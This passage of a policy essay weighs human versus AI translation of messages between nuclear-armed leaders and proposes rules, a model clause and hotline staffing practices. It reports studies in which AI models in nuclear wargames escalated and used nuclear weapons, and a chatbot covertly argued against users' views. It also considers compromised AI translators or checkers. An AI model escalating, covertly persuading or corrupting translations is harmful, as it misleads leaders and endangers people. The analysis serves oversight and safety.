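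| Year | Languages | Rank of the human translation | Human segments with at least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English to German | 1st and 3rd of 16 (two versions) | 30% |
| 2022 | English to Russian | 1st of 16 | 41% |
| 2022 | English to Chinese | 1st of 13 | 86% |
| 2023 | English to German | 1st of 13 | 59% |
| 2023 | Hebrew to English | 1st of 13 | 30% |
| 2023 | Chinese to English | 12th of 16 | 87% |
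| 2024 | English to German | 6th and 9th of 19 (two versions) | 42% |
| 2024 | English to Spanish | 8th of 15 | 19% |
| 2024 | Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 | 32% |

The claim that people translate more accurately in general is a poor defense of the rule. For Chinese to English, the annotators found errors in 87% of the human segments, and eleven entries beat the human version. Many of the errors were matters of style, and the translators were not linguists who had spent ten years reading one leader's letters, but models have also improved since 2024.

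In *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025), experts compared five translations of texts from 33 companies' reports. The companies' official translations ranked last, mainly for style, behind versions by language models given instructions about the text's purpose. The experts did not rate how serious each error was, because little depended on these texts.

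AI translations of political texts can be uneven or slanted. In *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, Lerner and Yvon (2025) had five open models translate 23,386 passages from European Parliament speeches, the closest material to diplomatic prose in these tests, among 21 languages. Translations were scored automatically, and those of speeches by the large parties of left and right scored higher than those of speeches by outsider parties. Gorovaia and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Smirnov, in which a disputed civil-society document could sound legitimate or illegitimate depending on whether the model was translating from Russian or Ukrainian.

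Lerner and Yvon's models were small by today's standards, so the size of the gap is weak evidence about current ones. Still, a leader explaining why a nuclear force has moved is saying something few leaders have ever said. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) similarly argues that there is so little training data from real nuclear crises that a system trained on other kinds of crisis is more likely to miss or misread the signals.

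Models do worse when drafting or summarising, because they have to restate a position in their own words. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) gave a model a debating proposition and one of five positions on it, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and asked for a short argument. In a second call, the same model saw only the proposition and the argument, and picked which of the five positions the argument expressed. They did this 100 times for each position on each of 112 topics. With ordinary prompts, none of the nine models kept the original position more than 70% of the time.

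Mild positions were lost most often. With OpenAI's GPT-5.4, strong agreement was preserved through the two steps 99.6% of the time and strong disagreement 98.2%, but plain "agree" only 14.7% and plain "disagree" 13.6%. The model's overall score rose from 59% to 78% with the best remedy, which combined more reasoning with an instruction to compare the text with the intended position and revise it.

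The request for an "argument" probably explains some of this, since people also overstate a case when asked to argue it. GPT-5.4 is also no longer a leading model. But overstatement is a bad kind of error for a hotline. A president who wants to object mildly might send an AI draft that reads as a strong objection, and a summariser at the other end might then make it sound stronger still.

*LLM-Powered Automatic Translation and Urgency in Crisis Scenarios* (Ticona and Anastasopoulos, 2026) tested the kind of urgency rating an AI system might attach to an incoming message. The study translated 100 emergency scenarios into 29 languages. People judged urgency consistently whatever the language. Llama 3.2, a small open model, rated a single scenario anywhere from "not urgent" to "critical". A frontier model working in Russian or Chinese would presumably do much better, but nobody seems to have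 published a test of this.

On this evidence, the case for full text is stronger than the case for human translators. Current AI systems translate very well but are less faithful when they restate a message, so the most useful single requirement would be that no summary replaces the original.

### Human mistakes, and whether AI could catch them

The history of mistranslation is the obvious argument against relying on human translators, although its two most famous cases are weaker evidence than writers often suggest. In July 1945 the Allies demanded Japan's surrender, and the Japanese prime minister, Suzuki Kantarō, answered a question about the demand at a press conference with the word *mokusatsu*. It can mean "no comment" or "treat with silent contempt", and the Americans took it in the second sense. According to Chatham House, language experts still dispute the case, and its effect on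 the decision to drop the atomic bombs is unclear. Because Suzuki's own word was ambiguous, the best any translator could have done was to give Harry Truman both readings.

When Nikita Khrushchev told Western ambassadors in Moscow in November 1956 "we will bury you", his interpreter, Viktor Sukhodrev, translated the Russian words accurately. Khrushchev had just said that history was on the Soviet side, so he probably meant that communism would outlast capitalism. Ambassadors walked out, but no military crisis followed. A machine that translated the sentence word for word would have caused the same offence.

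Two smaller cases that Chatham House mentions are better evidence of human error. In 2009 Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, gave the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, a red button that was supposed to say "reset" in Russian. It said "overcharge" instead, an error in a single word made when nobody was in a hurry. During the 2000s American analysts studying Chinese military writings relied on poor translations and treated unreliable news stories as official policy. Some, who already doubted China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first, concluded that China had secretly changed it.

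This kind of bias is the harder problem, because a translator who works among people expecting an attack may well expect one too. The usual remedy is a second translator, preferably one who hasn't attended the briefings. A translator can also explain why they chose "position" over "proper place", and others can usefully challenge the explanation. A language model can also generate an explanation, but it may have little to do with how the model produced the word.

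AI might be more useful as the second reader. It doesn't get tired, it can compare a translation with the original in seconds, and it would surely have caught "overcharge". The instructions in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) show how such a check could work. The model receives the original and the translation, marks each error, and rates it as minor or as significantly changing the meaning.

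Automatic checks have odd gaps, however. Kim and colleagues tested programs that grade a machine translation by comparing it with a human one. They corrupted the human translation to see whether the grade fell, as it should. When they added or removed a "not", the grade wrongly rose in only 2 to 7% of cases. When they swapped one name for another, it rose in 23% of cases with the best program and 98% with the worst. Language models are more capable than these programs and would probably miss fewer swaps, but missing even one could leave a leader believing that the wrong fleet is turning back.

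Zouhar and colleagues found that AI checkers are more useful when told exactly what to look for. They warn that a model asked in general terms whether a translation is right may overlook an error for the same reason that another model made it. It can usually check a specific point, such as whether the nurses are men. A hotline team could prepare specific questions in peacetime, such as whether each "not" is still there, whether each promise depends on the same condition as in the original, and which ships, missiles and places the sender names.

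It still matters whether the person or the machine translates first. A reviewer who starts from a fluent machine translation tends to interpret the original to fit it, and researchers have documented similar overreliance on automation among pilots and doctors. In the invented example above, a machine-first rule let a mistake through in one message in 2,500, but only because the human reviewer caught nine mistakes in ten. If the fluent English made the reviewer less careful, so that they caught only half, the figure would be one in 500. A human-first rule would match the original one in 2,500 if the AI checker caught 49 of every 50 human mistakes. Nobody has measured these rates for crisis messages. Until then, human-first looks safer, because a corrupted AI translator can write the sentence that the president reads, while a corrupted AI checker can raise a false alarm or fail to report a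 mistake.

### When an AI system explains the message

Translation becomes advice once someone asks what the other leader really wants. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) gives some idea of how models reason about that question. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Occasionally the game replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one and told only that model, so the opponent had to work out whether the move was an accident.

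No model accommodated its opponent or withdrew, and threats provoked counter-escalation more often than compliance. Peters (2026) reports in a Heritage Foundation commentary, *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of the conflicts. In one passage that Payne quotes, a model's output describes a mismatch between its opponent's words and actions, lists deception and poor impulse control as possible explanations, and concludes that deception should be assumed. Advice like that, attached to a message explaining an accidental launch, could do great harm even if the translation was entirely accurate.

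The study is weak evidence about translation, however. No model translated anything or advised a human leader. Each played to win in a role Payne had written for it, and newer models have since replaced all three. AI Frontiers objects that the set-up is unrealistic because no political leader would hand over the decision to use nuclear weapons or blindly follow a machine's advice. That is a fair criticism of the headlines about the study, but an AI system's summary can influence a discussion even if the leader doesn't obey the system.

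Payne's most useful result for a hotline may be how much deadlines changed behaviour. GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline, often by being passive, and won 75% of games with one, where it became much more aggressive. Officials who tested a model on calm messages without a deadline might learn little about how it would describe one that demanded an answer in twenty minutes.

Experiments suggest that a slanted AI system would have much more influence when arguing openly than covertly. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI persuaded people better than debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot that quietly argued against their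 view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

The weak covert effect is mildly reassuring about an assistant that drops hints over many weeks, but less so about a mistranslation. The people in that experiment already had opinions about the policy and could hear about it elsewhere, whereas a president reading a mistranslated sentence from Moscow has no reason to resist it, because it looks like a fact about what Moscow said. The open-persuasion results are more relevant to AI advice. If a system can out-argue debate champions, the leader should read a message before seeing the system's account of it.

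### Scarce translators and a leader's other sources

Another objection is that some governments could not find enough good translators, but this seems manageable for most pairs of nuclear-armed states. English, Russian, Chinese and French are widely taught, and Indian and Pakistani officials can write to each other in English. Korean and Hebrew would be harder for some capitals, as would pairs such as Chinese and Hindi, but a link that carries a handful of messages a year needs only a small team. AI is also a poor substitute where translators are scarce, because languages with few translators tend to have little training data. In Ticona and Anastasopoulos's tests of health information, the models performed very poorly in Ganda and Tigrinya, though leaders of nuclear-armed states are unlikely to write in either language.

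A harder objection to answer is that protecting one message achieves little when AI shapes everything else the leader sees. Peters wants the Pentagon to use models that predict an adversary's reactions. In his hypothetical example, a model predicts that if the United States destroyed a naval base on Hainan with conventional weapons, there would be a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan and a 12% chance of a nuclear reply. He would treat such figures as one input among several, but a president who has just seen them will read Xi's next message with them in mind, however carefully someone has translated it. A full-text rule doesn't prevent this, and it also fails if officials bypass the channel and use a chatbot on their phones.

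But the spread of AI elsewhere is also a reason to keep one source separate. *The Algorithm and the Bomb* (Nazir and Imtiaz, 2026) describes AI-generated audio from the India–Pakistan fighting of May 2025 in which a senior Pakistani commander seemed to declare a nuclear alert. The audio spread faster than intelligence services could check it. An Indian prime minister who heard it would want to ask Islamabad directly. If the same AI model had summarised the social media reports, written the intelligence brief and translated the reply, the same fault could affect all three, and they would appear to confirm one another. A reply that a person had read in the original language would at least be separate evidence.

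## Writing the rule: stages, permitted tools and exceptions

A government that wants that separate evidence in a crisis has to decide beforehand who may handle the message, at what stage and with which software. The rule must also be short enough for a duty officer to follow without consulting a lawyer.

### Which channels, people and messages the rule covers

Defining the rule's scope by sender and addressee is safer than listing named channels, such as the Washington–Moscow link and the 1998 line to Beijing. The rule would then cover any message from the leader of a nuclear-armed country to the president, whatever route it takes. A list of channels is the simplest scope, but it would miss a message that came through an embassy or that a defence minister passed on.

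That wording leaves out lower ranks. Defence ministries and military commands exchange far more messages than leaders do, including any that would be sent under the unsigned US–China memorandum, and several more people usually have a chance to catch a mistake there before it reaches a president. They could adopt a similar rule later. A government that tried to cover everyone at once would probably run short of translators and start granting waivers.

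The rule should cover every message between the leaders, not only those about nuclear weapons. A narrower rule would require someone to sort messages by subject, and if an AI system did the sorting, it would already have come between the leaders. It could also miss a message about a collision at sea that didn't mention nuclear weapons. Covering every message, including birthday greetings, adds little work because there are so few, and the routine ones give the translators practice. Only pre-agreed notices and the operators' test messages need an exemption, and a person should decide what counts as a test.

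The rule must also bind everyone who handles the text. In the 1977 American procedure, the translators worked in the Pentagon and the staff who took the message to the president worked in the White House. An order from the secretary of defence would bind the translators, but a White House aide could still paste their translation into a chatbot.

### What it requires at each stage

For an incoming message, the main requirement is that a person works from the original rather than from someone else's English version. A full-text rule can allow summaries, but it should stop them from replacing the message or arriving before it. The rule can control only papers and screens, so it can't prevent a secretary of state from saying that the other side is backing down.

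Assessments of tone and intent should go on a separate page that the president sees after the message. Shanahan wants national security leaders to require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment behind nuclear options. For leaders' messages, disclosure should also cover older papers, because a psychological profile of Xi that an AI system helped write in the spring can affect how advisers read his letter in the autumn.

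Replies are short and the president has to approve every word, so drafting them without AI adds little work. It also avoids language models' tendency to turn mild positions into strong ones. It is harder to write English that will keep its meaning when the recipient's side translates it. "The United States will not sanction further action" could mean that Washington will not approve the action or that it will not punish it. A linguist who knows the recipient's language should check the draft for such phrases before the president approves it.

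After approval, nobody should change the text. The rule should also forbid staff from attaching an AI-made Chinese or Russian version as a courtesy. With both versions in hand, the recipient would have two texts that might not match, and might rely on the one that no American official had read.

### Tool by tool

A usable rule has to name the tools it covers, because "no AI" is unclear. The main American definition, from a 2020 law, covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people have set. Recent Senate bills use the same definition, as does *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump's directive on AI in national security. Read literally, the definition includes a spelling checker that recommends a correction.

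Spell-checking a draft is mostly harmless, but automatic correction is dangerous. If an aide mistypes "not", the software may change it to "now", and "we are now moving our submarines" is also a grammatical sentence. Comparing the text with what the president approved would expose the change, provided that the checker ran only before approval. Nobody should run a spell-checker on an incoming original, because it could alter the only evidence anyone can use to check the translation.

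A digital dictionary with fixed entries lists several meanings and leaves the choice to the translator. Another linguist who has the original message can spot a bad choice. Some newer dictionaries use a language model to offer only the meaning that best fits the sentence, which amounts to machine translation one phrase at a time. An online dictionary also reveals to its owner, and to anyone who has broken into its servers, which words the president's translators look up. The rule could allow dictionaries that work offline and show every meaning.

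Speech-to-text matters when leaders talk instead of writing. Many speakers from southern China pronounce *sì* (four) and *shí* (ten) almost alike, so the software could transcribe "four ships" as "ten ships", and there would be no written original to check the transcript against. The rule should therefore treat the recording as the original and require a person to listen to it before anyone relies on the transcript.

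If a machine translation drops a "not", anyone who reads the original language can catch it by comparing the two texts, but a line-by-line check can miss a shift in tone that makes the whole message more threatening.

Attaching the full text to an AI summary does little good if the president reads only the summary. Someone has to read the original to notice what the summary left out, and the purpose of a summary is to save people from doing so.

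An AI-drafted reply has no original, because the only earlier version is in the president's head. The president would notice a wrong demand but might accept a tone that nobody chose. If an aide writes down the president's points before drafting begins, someone can at least compare the draft with those notes.

### Three versions of the rule

Under a human-only rule, no AI system processes the words of a message from its arrival until the president reads it, or at any point in writing the reply. Anyone in the room can see whether staff are obeying, and an attacker has no model to corrupt. The rule also keeps translators in practice. Participants in a workshop described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) worried that people lose skills as they rely more on machines, and a translator who mostly corrects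 machine drafts will eventually be worse at translating without them. The drawback is that a second reader has to be another person, who may be asleep when the message arrives.

A human-first rule permits use of the AI system only after the translator has finished and signed the English text. The system compares the translation with the original and lists possible errors, and the translator decides what to change. This adds a second check that isn't affected by fatigue, while the translator still writes every sentence the president reads.

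Under a machine-first rule, the AI system translates the message immediately, and a person checks the English against the original before it goes up the chain. This is the fastest option that includes a human check, though the minutes saved depend on where the translators are. It suits long documents better than crisis messages. Presenters at the same workshop were less worried about AI output that people can check without time pressure than about output meant to support a rapid decision. People can check a machine translation of a trade letter without time pressure, but a translated message about missiles is usually needed for a rapid decision.

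The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* warns that over-reliance on AI can leave the person responsible for the final decision merely watching the machine make it. It recommends testing systems with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure. Before adopting a machine-first rule, a government could plant errors in practice messages and count how many a tired reviewer catches.

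A sensible drafter might treat the tools as follows.

| Tool | Human-only | Human-first | Machine-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spell-checking | Outgoing drafts only, before approval | Same | Same |
| Offline dictionary with fixed entries | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Speech-to-text | Forbidden | To check a person's transcript | First draft, checked against the recording |
| Machine translation | Forbidden | Forbidden as a draft; AI may check the finished English | First draft, with human review |
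| AI summary | Forbidden | Forbidden | Only after the president has the full text |
| AI-drafted reply | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

### A collision at sea under each version

Suppose China's leader sends the following message in Chinese. The message is invented and is about 250 words long in English, with one word left untranslated.

> Mr President: At 2.40 this morning, Beijing time, an American destroyer and a Chinese frigate collided in the South China Sea, about 90 nautical miles south-east of Hainan. The frigate has lost power and is taking on water. Four Chinese sailors are dead and eleven are missing. The American ship entered the area despite repeated radio warnings and turned across the frigate's bow. China holds the American side responsible, demands a full account, and lodges a solemn protest. The search for the missing sailors continues in darkness and heavy seas, and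 the American destroyer remains two miles from the frigate. I have authorised the commander at the scene to carry out the necessary *chǔzhì*. Further Chinese ships and aircraft will arrive within three hours. American ships and aircraft should keep at least ten nautical miles away, so that there is no further misunderstanding. I have not raised the readiness of any Chinese forces outside the area, and I do not intend to do so as long as the American side shows restraint. The two navies have procedures for unexpected encounters at sea, and I ask you to instruct your commanders to follow them strictly. The Chinese people will find the loss of these young men hard to bear. How this incident develops depends on what the American side does in the next few hours. I am ready to speak with you by telephone at six o'clock, Beijing time. I hope you will treat this matter calmly.

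*Chǔzhì* means dealing with something. Chinese officials use it for emergency work such as rescue and firefighting, and for dealing with an intruder. The sentences around it mention both the missing sailors and the American destroyer. The commander may therefore have permission to pull men out of the water and tow the frigate, or permission to act against the American ship.

Under the human-only rule, a good translator would write "the necessary measures" and add a note with both readings. The president could then ask which was meant, either in the telephone call or by sending a question at once. But the translator might not notice the ambiguity. One who had spent the evening among officers convinced that the Chinese frigate had rammed the destroyer might write "to deal with it as necessary". Unless a second linguist read the Chinese, the president would never learn of the other reading.

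The human-first rule adds another chance to catch that. If the team's prepared questions include "What orders has the sender given, and against whom could they apply?", the AI system should flag the word, and the translator can add the note. If the system is faulty or compromised and flags nothing, the president sees the same text as under the human-only rule. The result would be worse only if the translator grew careless because the system was there to check the work.

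Under the machine-first rule, the AI system might write "I have authorised the on-scene commander to take necessary action." The reviewer compares this with the Chinese and approves it, because "action" is an acceptable translation. But the president reads it straight after a sentence about an American destroyer two miles away, so it sounds like permission to open fire. The Chinese was ambiguous, and a line-by-line check would not catch the loss of that ambiguity.

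A current frontier model might well spot the ambiguity sooner than a tired person and could list both readings if instructed to, which is a good reason to use one as the checker. A government that still preferred to have the machine translate first could reduce the risk by making the reviewer read the Chinese and note every order, threat and promise before opening the English. This would take up some of the time the government had hoped to save.

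### Why a quick gist is hard to take back

A gist would reach the president within seconds. For this message it might read "China blames US for fatal collision, authorises commander to act; more forces due in three hours." That wording chooses one meaning of *chǔzhì* and omits both the offer to talk and the fact that the readiness of China's other forces has not changed. The full translation would show the ambiguity and the missing details a few minutes later, so the harm might seem temporary.

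Psychological research suggests otherwise. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 when the wheel stopped at 10, and 45 when it stopped at 65. The number was irrelevant, but it served as an anchor, a starting point from which people adjusted too little. A gist would presumably be a stronger anchor, because the president has good reason to think it relevant.

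*Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, is closer to the case of a corrected message. People read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers who remembered the correction still used the paint and gas to explain the explosions and thick smoke. They did so less when the correction came with another explanation of the fire.

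Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, would make matters worse. Shanahan expects it to be strongest when time is short and the situation is ambiguous and stressful. Those conditions are present most times someone would want a gist. The 2025 workshop report mentions considerable research in which people followed a machine's instructions even when they had obvious reasons not to.

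None of these experiments involved a president or a translated message, and a president has advisers who can object. Still, the fire study suggests a practical rule for when an AI version is already on the screen. Silently replacing the text would leave the old explanation in place, so the person who brings the human translation should say what the earlier version got wrong and why: "The first version said the commander could act. The Chinese word may only mean rescue."

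Ordinarily, the alert sent before the translation should give only the message's sender, time and length. If the message is long, the translator can send finished paragraphs in order. The president would still read the accusation before the reassurance, but that is the order the sender chose.

### Wording that American law and policy already offer

American officials have been trying to put human control of nuclear weapons into words since at least 2021, when the National Security Commission on AI recommended restrictions on AI in decisions to use them. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* includes two former officials' accounts of what followed. Chris McGuire, then at the White House, suggested a public statement, and Defense Department staff seemed to find the idea strange. McGuire recalls that the sentence about keeping a human in the loop got into the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review almost because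 they had bigger matters to fight over. He also calls the slogan "no AI in NC3" profoundly wrong, because AI will help with early warning and detection.

A general ban on AI in nuclear communications would draw opposition from people whose sensors and networks depend on it. They would have little reason to oppose a rule that covers only who translates a few messages between leaders.

The Biden White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) turned the 2022 sentence into an internal prohibition and kept the word "informing". It also barred agencies from circulating intelligence reports based solely on AI output without a warning that readers would recognise. Together, the two prohibitions would have covered a good part of the translation problem.

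Neither is in force now. NSPM-11, signed on 5 June 2026, rescinded the memorandum behind the framework, along with its associated guidance. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls the old memorandum outdated and a burden on AI adoption. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, by the American privacy group EPIC, objects that the new one gives agencies little idea how to protect rights in practice. NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons, though the classified annex it orders on sensitive issues might. It also tells agencies to give national security staff the most advanced models without delay. An official who wanted AI translation in the Situation Room could cite that instruction.

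Drafters could borrow from NSPM-11, which requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. A hotline team should want the same guarantee for its checker, since an unannounced update could change how the system handles a Russian conditional.

U.S. Congress' *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence bill for 2025, also makes it American policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". The safeguards it lists include "the validation of communications from command authorities" and "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. The provision protects orders from the president, not messages from foreign leaders, but it is close enough that a later Congress could cover those messages by adding one line, "and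 the accurate translation of communications from foreign leaders". Congress would also need to replace "should" with "shall".

The newest proposals are narrower on this point. In June 2026 Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would stop the secretary of defence from using AI for the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. The bill leaves out the word "informing". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee put most of the bill's text into its draft of the 2027 defence bill, extending the ban to detonation but leaving out nuclear targeting. Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) compared the two chambers' versions in mid-October,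 when the full House had passed its bill but the Senate had only the committee's draft.

A message rule could copy more from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's U.S. Senate bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. The bill requires a named person or chain of people to be accountable for decisions in each high-consequence use of AI. They must be trained in how the system fails, have access to the information behind its output as far as technically feasible, and be able in practice to override it. For a translation, that access means being able to read the original. The bill also requires logs and fallback procedures. It lists nuclear command, control and communications among possible high-consequence uses, but the secretary of defence would have to designate most such uses, and might never designate hotline translation.

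All of these bills bind the Defense Department. None would reach the White House aide with the chatbot.

### Exceptions, and who may use them

The rule needs exceptions, because without them somebody would break it in the first emergency and nobody would respect it afterwards. But an enemy might be able to create the conditions for an exception. For example, someone who had corrupted the emergency translation software might cut a telephone line to make the human translator unreachable. The emergency software therefore needs the most protection, even though staff will hardly ever use it.

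If no translator is available, the senior duty officer could send up a machine translation of the whole message, marked as unchecked, while staff keep trying to reach one. The officer should first have to call the translator on duty and at least one reserve. Staff should record each use of this exception, because needing it every month means the government has hired too few translators.

A damaged link calls for a different exception. If the text arrives with gaps, the operators may relax the full-text requirement, but they have no reason to relax the requirement for a human translator. A language model must not fill the gaps, because it can easily produce something plausible but wrong. In "we will … launch", for example, the missing word could be "not". The operators should deliver the fragment with the gap visible and ask for a repeat. If the repeat fails, they should use another route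 or a pre-agreed notice.

The most difficult case is a warning of attack, when the president may have only minutes and should not have to wait for a perfect translation. A total exemption would be a mistake, because a wrong translation could do the most harm at this time. A compromise is to send the president the full machine translation at once, marked as unchecked, while a linguist translates the original aloud on the same conference call. Only the president, the national security adviser or the officer running the warning conference should be able to invoke this exception, so that an aide can't use it just because the translator seems slow.

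The 2024 framework let an agency's chief AI officer waive the framework's risk-management practices, but not its prohibitions, for up to a year at a time. The officer could not delegate this power, and had to give reasons in writing and report each waiver to the head of the agency and the national security adviser within three days. That process would suit a planned trial of new checking software, but would be useless at the moment a message arrives. Gillibrand's bill has a better model for emergencies. It would let the secretary of defence notify Congress up to 48 hours after a new deployment, with a statement of the circumstances.

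### A model clause

The following text illustrates the human-first version of the rule for the American case. It is not taken from any law or published proposal, and no government has adopted it.

> 1. This rule applies to every message to the President from the head of state or government of a nuclear-armed country, by any route, and to every reply. It binds all staff who handle them.
> 2. The President shall receive the whole message in English with the original attached. No summary or assessment shall reach the President first.
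> 3. A person who reads the sender's language shall translate the original without first seeing any AI version of it. Where a phrase has two reasonable meanings that could lead to different decisions, the translation shall give both.
> 4. An approved AI system may then list possible errors. The translator shall decide on each one and record the reason.
> 5. Any assessment of the message shall state whether AI contributed to it.
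> 6. No AI system shall draft, rewrite or translate a reply. Staff shall send the words the President approved.
> 7. If staff cannot reach a translator, the senior duty officer may send a complete machine translation marked UNCHECKED. During a warning of attack, the President, the National Security Adviser or the officer running the warning conference may authorise this. A translator shall replace the machine translation as soon as possible and point out every important difference. The person who authorised the machine translation shall report its use within 48 hours.
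> 8. No one shall use AI to restore missing text.

Item 3 will cause the most argument, because a translator who offers two meanings for everything is no help. The limit to meanings "that could lead to different decisions" is meant to prevent this, but it requires the translator to judge what might matter to a president. Someone who knows both Chinese and military affairs would do this better than a fine literary translator. Item 2 also covers summaries written by people, which seems right because the fire experiment used ordinary written reports and no AI.

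### Order, law, joint statement or annex

An internal presidential order is the quickest way to adopt such a clause. It can bind both the Pentagon and the White House, and its sensitive parts can stay secret. But it can be undone just as quickly, and the 2024 framework lasted less than twenty months.

A law is harder to repeal than a presidential order and can fund translators, which an order cannot do by itself. But a law takes much longer to pass, and legislators tend to narrow the text. A president might also argue that Congress has no authority to decide how the White House reads its diplomatic messages. That argument would be weaker if Congress funded a permanent team of linguists, required an annual report on the exceptions used, and let the president decide the sequence of work.

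Neither an order nor a law would bind Moscow or Beijing, but a joint statement would at least record a shared intention. Pranay Vaddi, who was the senior arms control official on Biden's National Security Council, says in the ChinaTalk discussion that the United States spent a couple of years trying to get China to make a statement like the 2022 one. He counts the Lima sentence as a win but would not call it an agreement. SIPRI's *Advancing governance at the nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm peace research institute, finds that statements on nuclear AI still centre on keeping a human in the loop. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) adds that governments share no definition of that phrase or of "human control". A statement about messages could avoid both terms by saying "A person who reads the sender's language will read the original", which Chinese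 and American officials could translate without much dispute.

An annex to a crisis-communications agreement could be more exact. The 1963 hotline memorandum had an annex on equipment, and officials could add a page on language to a similar document. That page should cover what each side needs from the other: the sender uses its own language, adds no machine-made courtesy translation, numbers each message so that a missing one is obvious, and repeats damaged text on request. The recipient can see for itself whether the sender has done most of this. Each government could keep its rules for translating incoming messages in an internal order, which a president could sign long before negotiators agreed on the annex.

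## Running the channel: translators, terminals and proof of identity

A president can quickly order that people translate crisis messages, but carrying out the order requires having someone who reads Russian awake and near the terminal at all hours, although most weeks bring only test messages. It also requires making sure that the Russian on the translator's screen is what Moscow sent. The Pentagon has staffed its Moscow link around the clock since 1963, and two of its former translators have described the work in public.

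### Who translates for the Moscow link

Richardson (2009) interviewed Craig Bell, chief of the link's American end from 2004 to 2008, for *The Hotline* in the magazine Russian Life. Bell's teams worked rotating eight-hour shifts, each with a presidential translator and a presidential communicator, who ran the equipment. The teams tested the link every hour, kept track of the encryption equipment and took part in national crisis exercises.

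*The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a history on the blog Electrospaces, reports that Washington sends its tests on even hours and Moscow on odd ones. The test messages are deliberately harmless, usually poems, short stories or passages about nature and music. Glenn Nordin, who translated on the link from 1963 to 1966, used to send the Soviets extracts from an American geography schoolbook, as Vergun reported in *Hotline, now 50 years old, continues to promote dialog with Russians* (2013).

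Incoming tests also give the translators practice. Under Bell, the translator on duty put each new one into English, the translator on the next shift reviewed it, and the chief certified it before it was filed. Together, these duties took less than a quarter of a typical shift. The translators spent most of the rest reading Russian, doing practice translations and watching Russian television news, or films at night and at weekends. Several days a week, teachers from the Defense Language Institute came in to give about two hours of individual lessons.

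This looks like idleness to a budget officer. It apparently looked that way in Nordin's time too, because the team also had to edit a daily summary of military events for the secretary of defence. A manager today might fill the quiet hours by having the translators correct machine translations for another office. That would gradually train them to start from a machine's English, the habit a human-first rule is meant to avoid.

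The translators have years of experience with Russian before they start. Nordin spent a year at the army's language school in California, served in Germany as a linguist, and later studied for two years at an army institute in Bavaria where Soviet defectors taught most subjects in Russian. Bell measured ability on the American government's language scale, which runs from 0 to 5. He thought a translator who was comfortable at level 3, roughly professional competence, could handle any official message, but he trained his staff on harder texts. One was a passage about politics that included the words "horses, people", which a translator eventually traced to Lermontov's poem *Borodino*, where they describe noise and confusion. A current AI model could probably identify the line at once, which is one more reason to let a model check the translation afterwards.

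A crisis message can be ambiguous even when its language is simple. Bell argued that leaders write plainly in a crisis because they want the other side to understand them, and that is probably true of their grammar. The sentence about *chǔzhì* in the collision message was easy Chinese, but translators had to notice that it could refer either to rescue or to force. The test for a level 3 certificate doesn't cover that skill. Someone who has spent years reading Chinese naval statements is more likely to notice the ambiguity than someone with a better score and no knowledge of the subject.

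According to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline*, when a real message arrives, the team locks the doors and comes directly under the president's authority. The translator first makes a sight translation, putting the Russian into English while reading it, to judge whether to call the president and translate aloud over a secure line. If the message is less urgent, the translator writes a rough version for the White House, and State Department translators later help produce the official one. Bell confirms that the first draft goes to the president as soon as it is ready and is reviewed afterward.

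American practice, at least as Bell described it in 2009, already put a human translator first, but nobody checked that translator's work before the president first read the message. One officer decided how urgent the message was and chose the first English words the president saw, while the other person in the room ran the equipment. They worked in a command centre full of people who might be expecting an attack.

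The team's official job is to translate written Russian into English, and it does not normally interpret conversations. During the war in Georgia in August 2008, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Admiral Mike Mullen, wanted to speak to the Russian chief of staff immediately. The defence secretary's voice line had no interpreters on duty, so Bell and one of the translators filled in, alternating twelve-hour shifts for about two weeks. Bell had done very little interpreting before. He estimates that interpreters convey only 80 to 85% of what a speaker says. A couple of times, he corrected his Russian counterpart to head off a misunderstanding. When two leaders talk by telephone, each should have a linguist checking the other side's interpreting for such errors.

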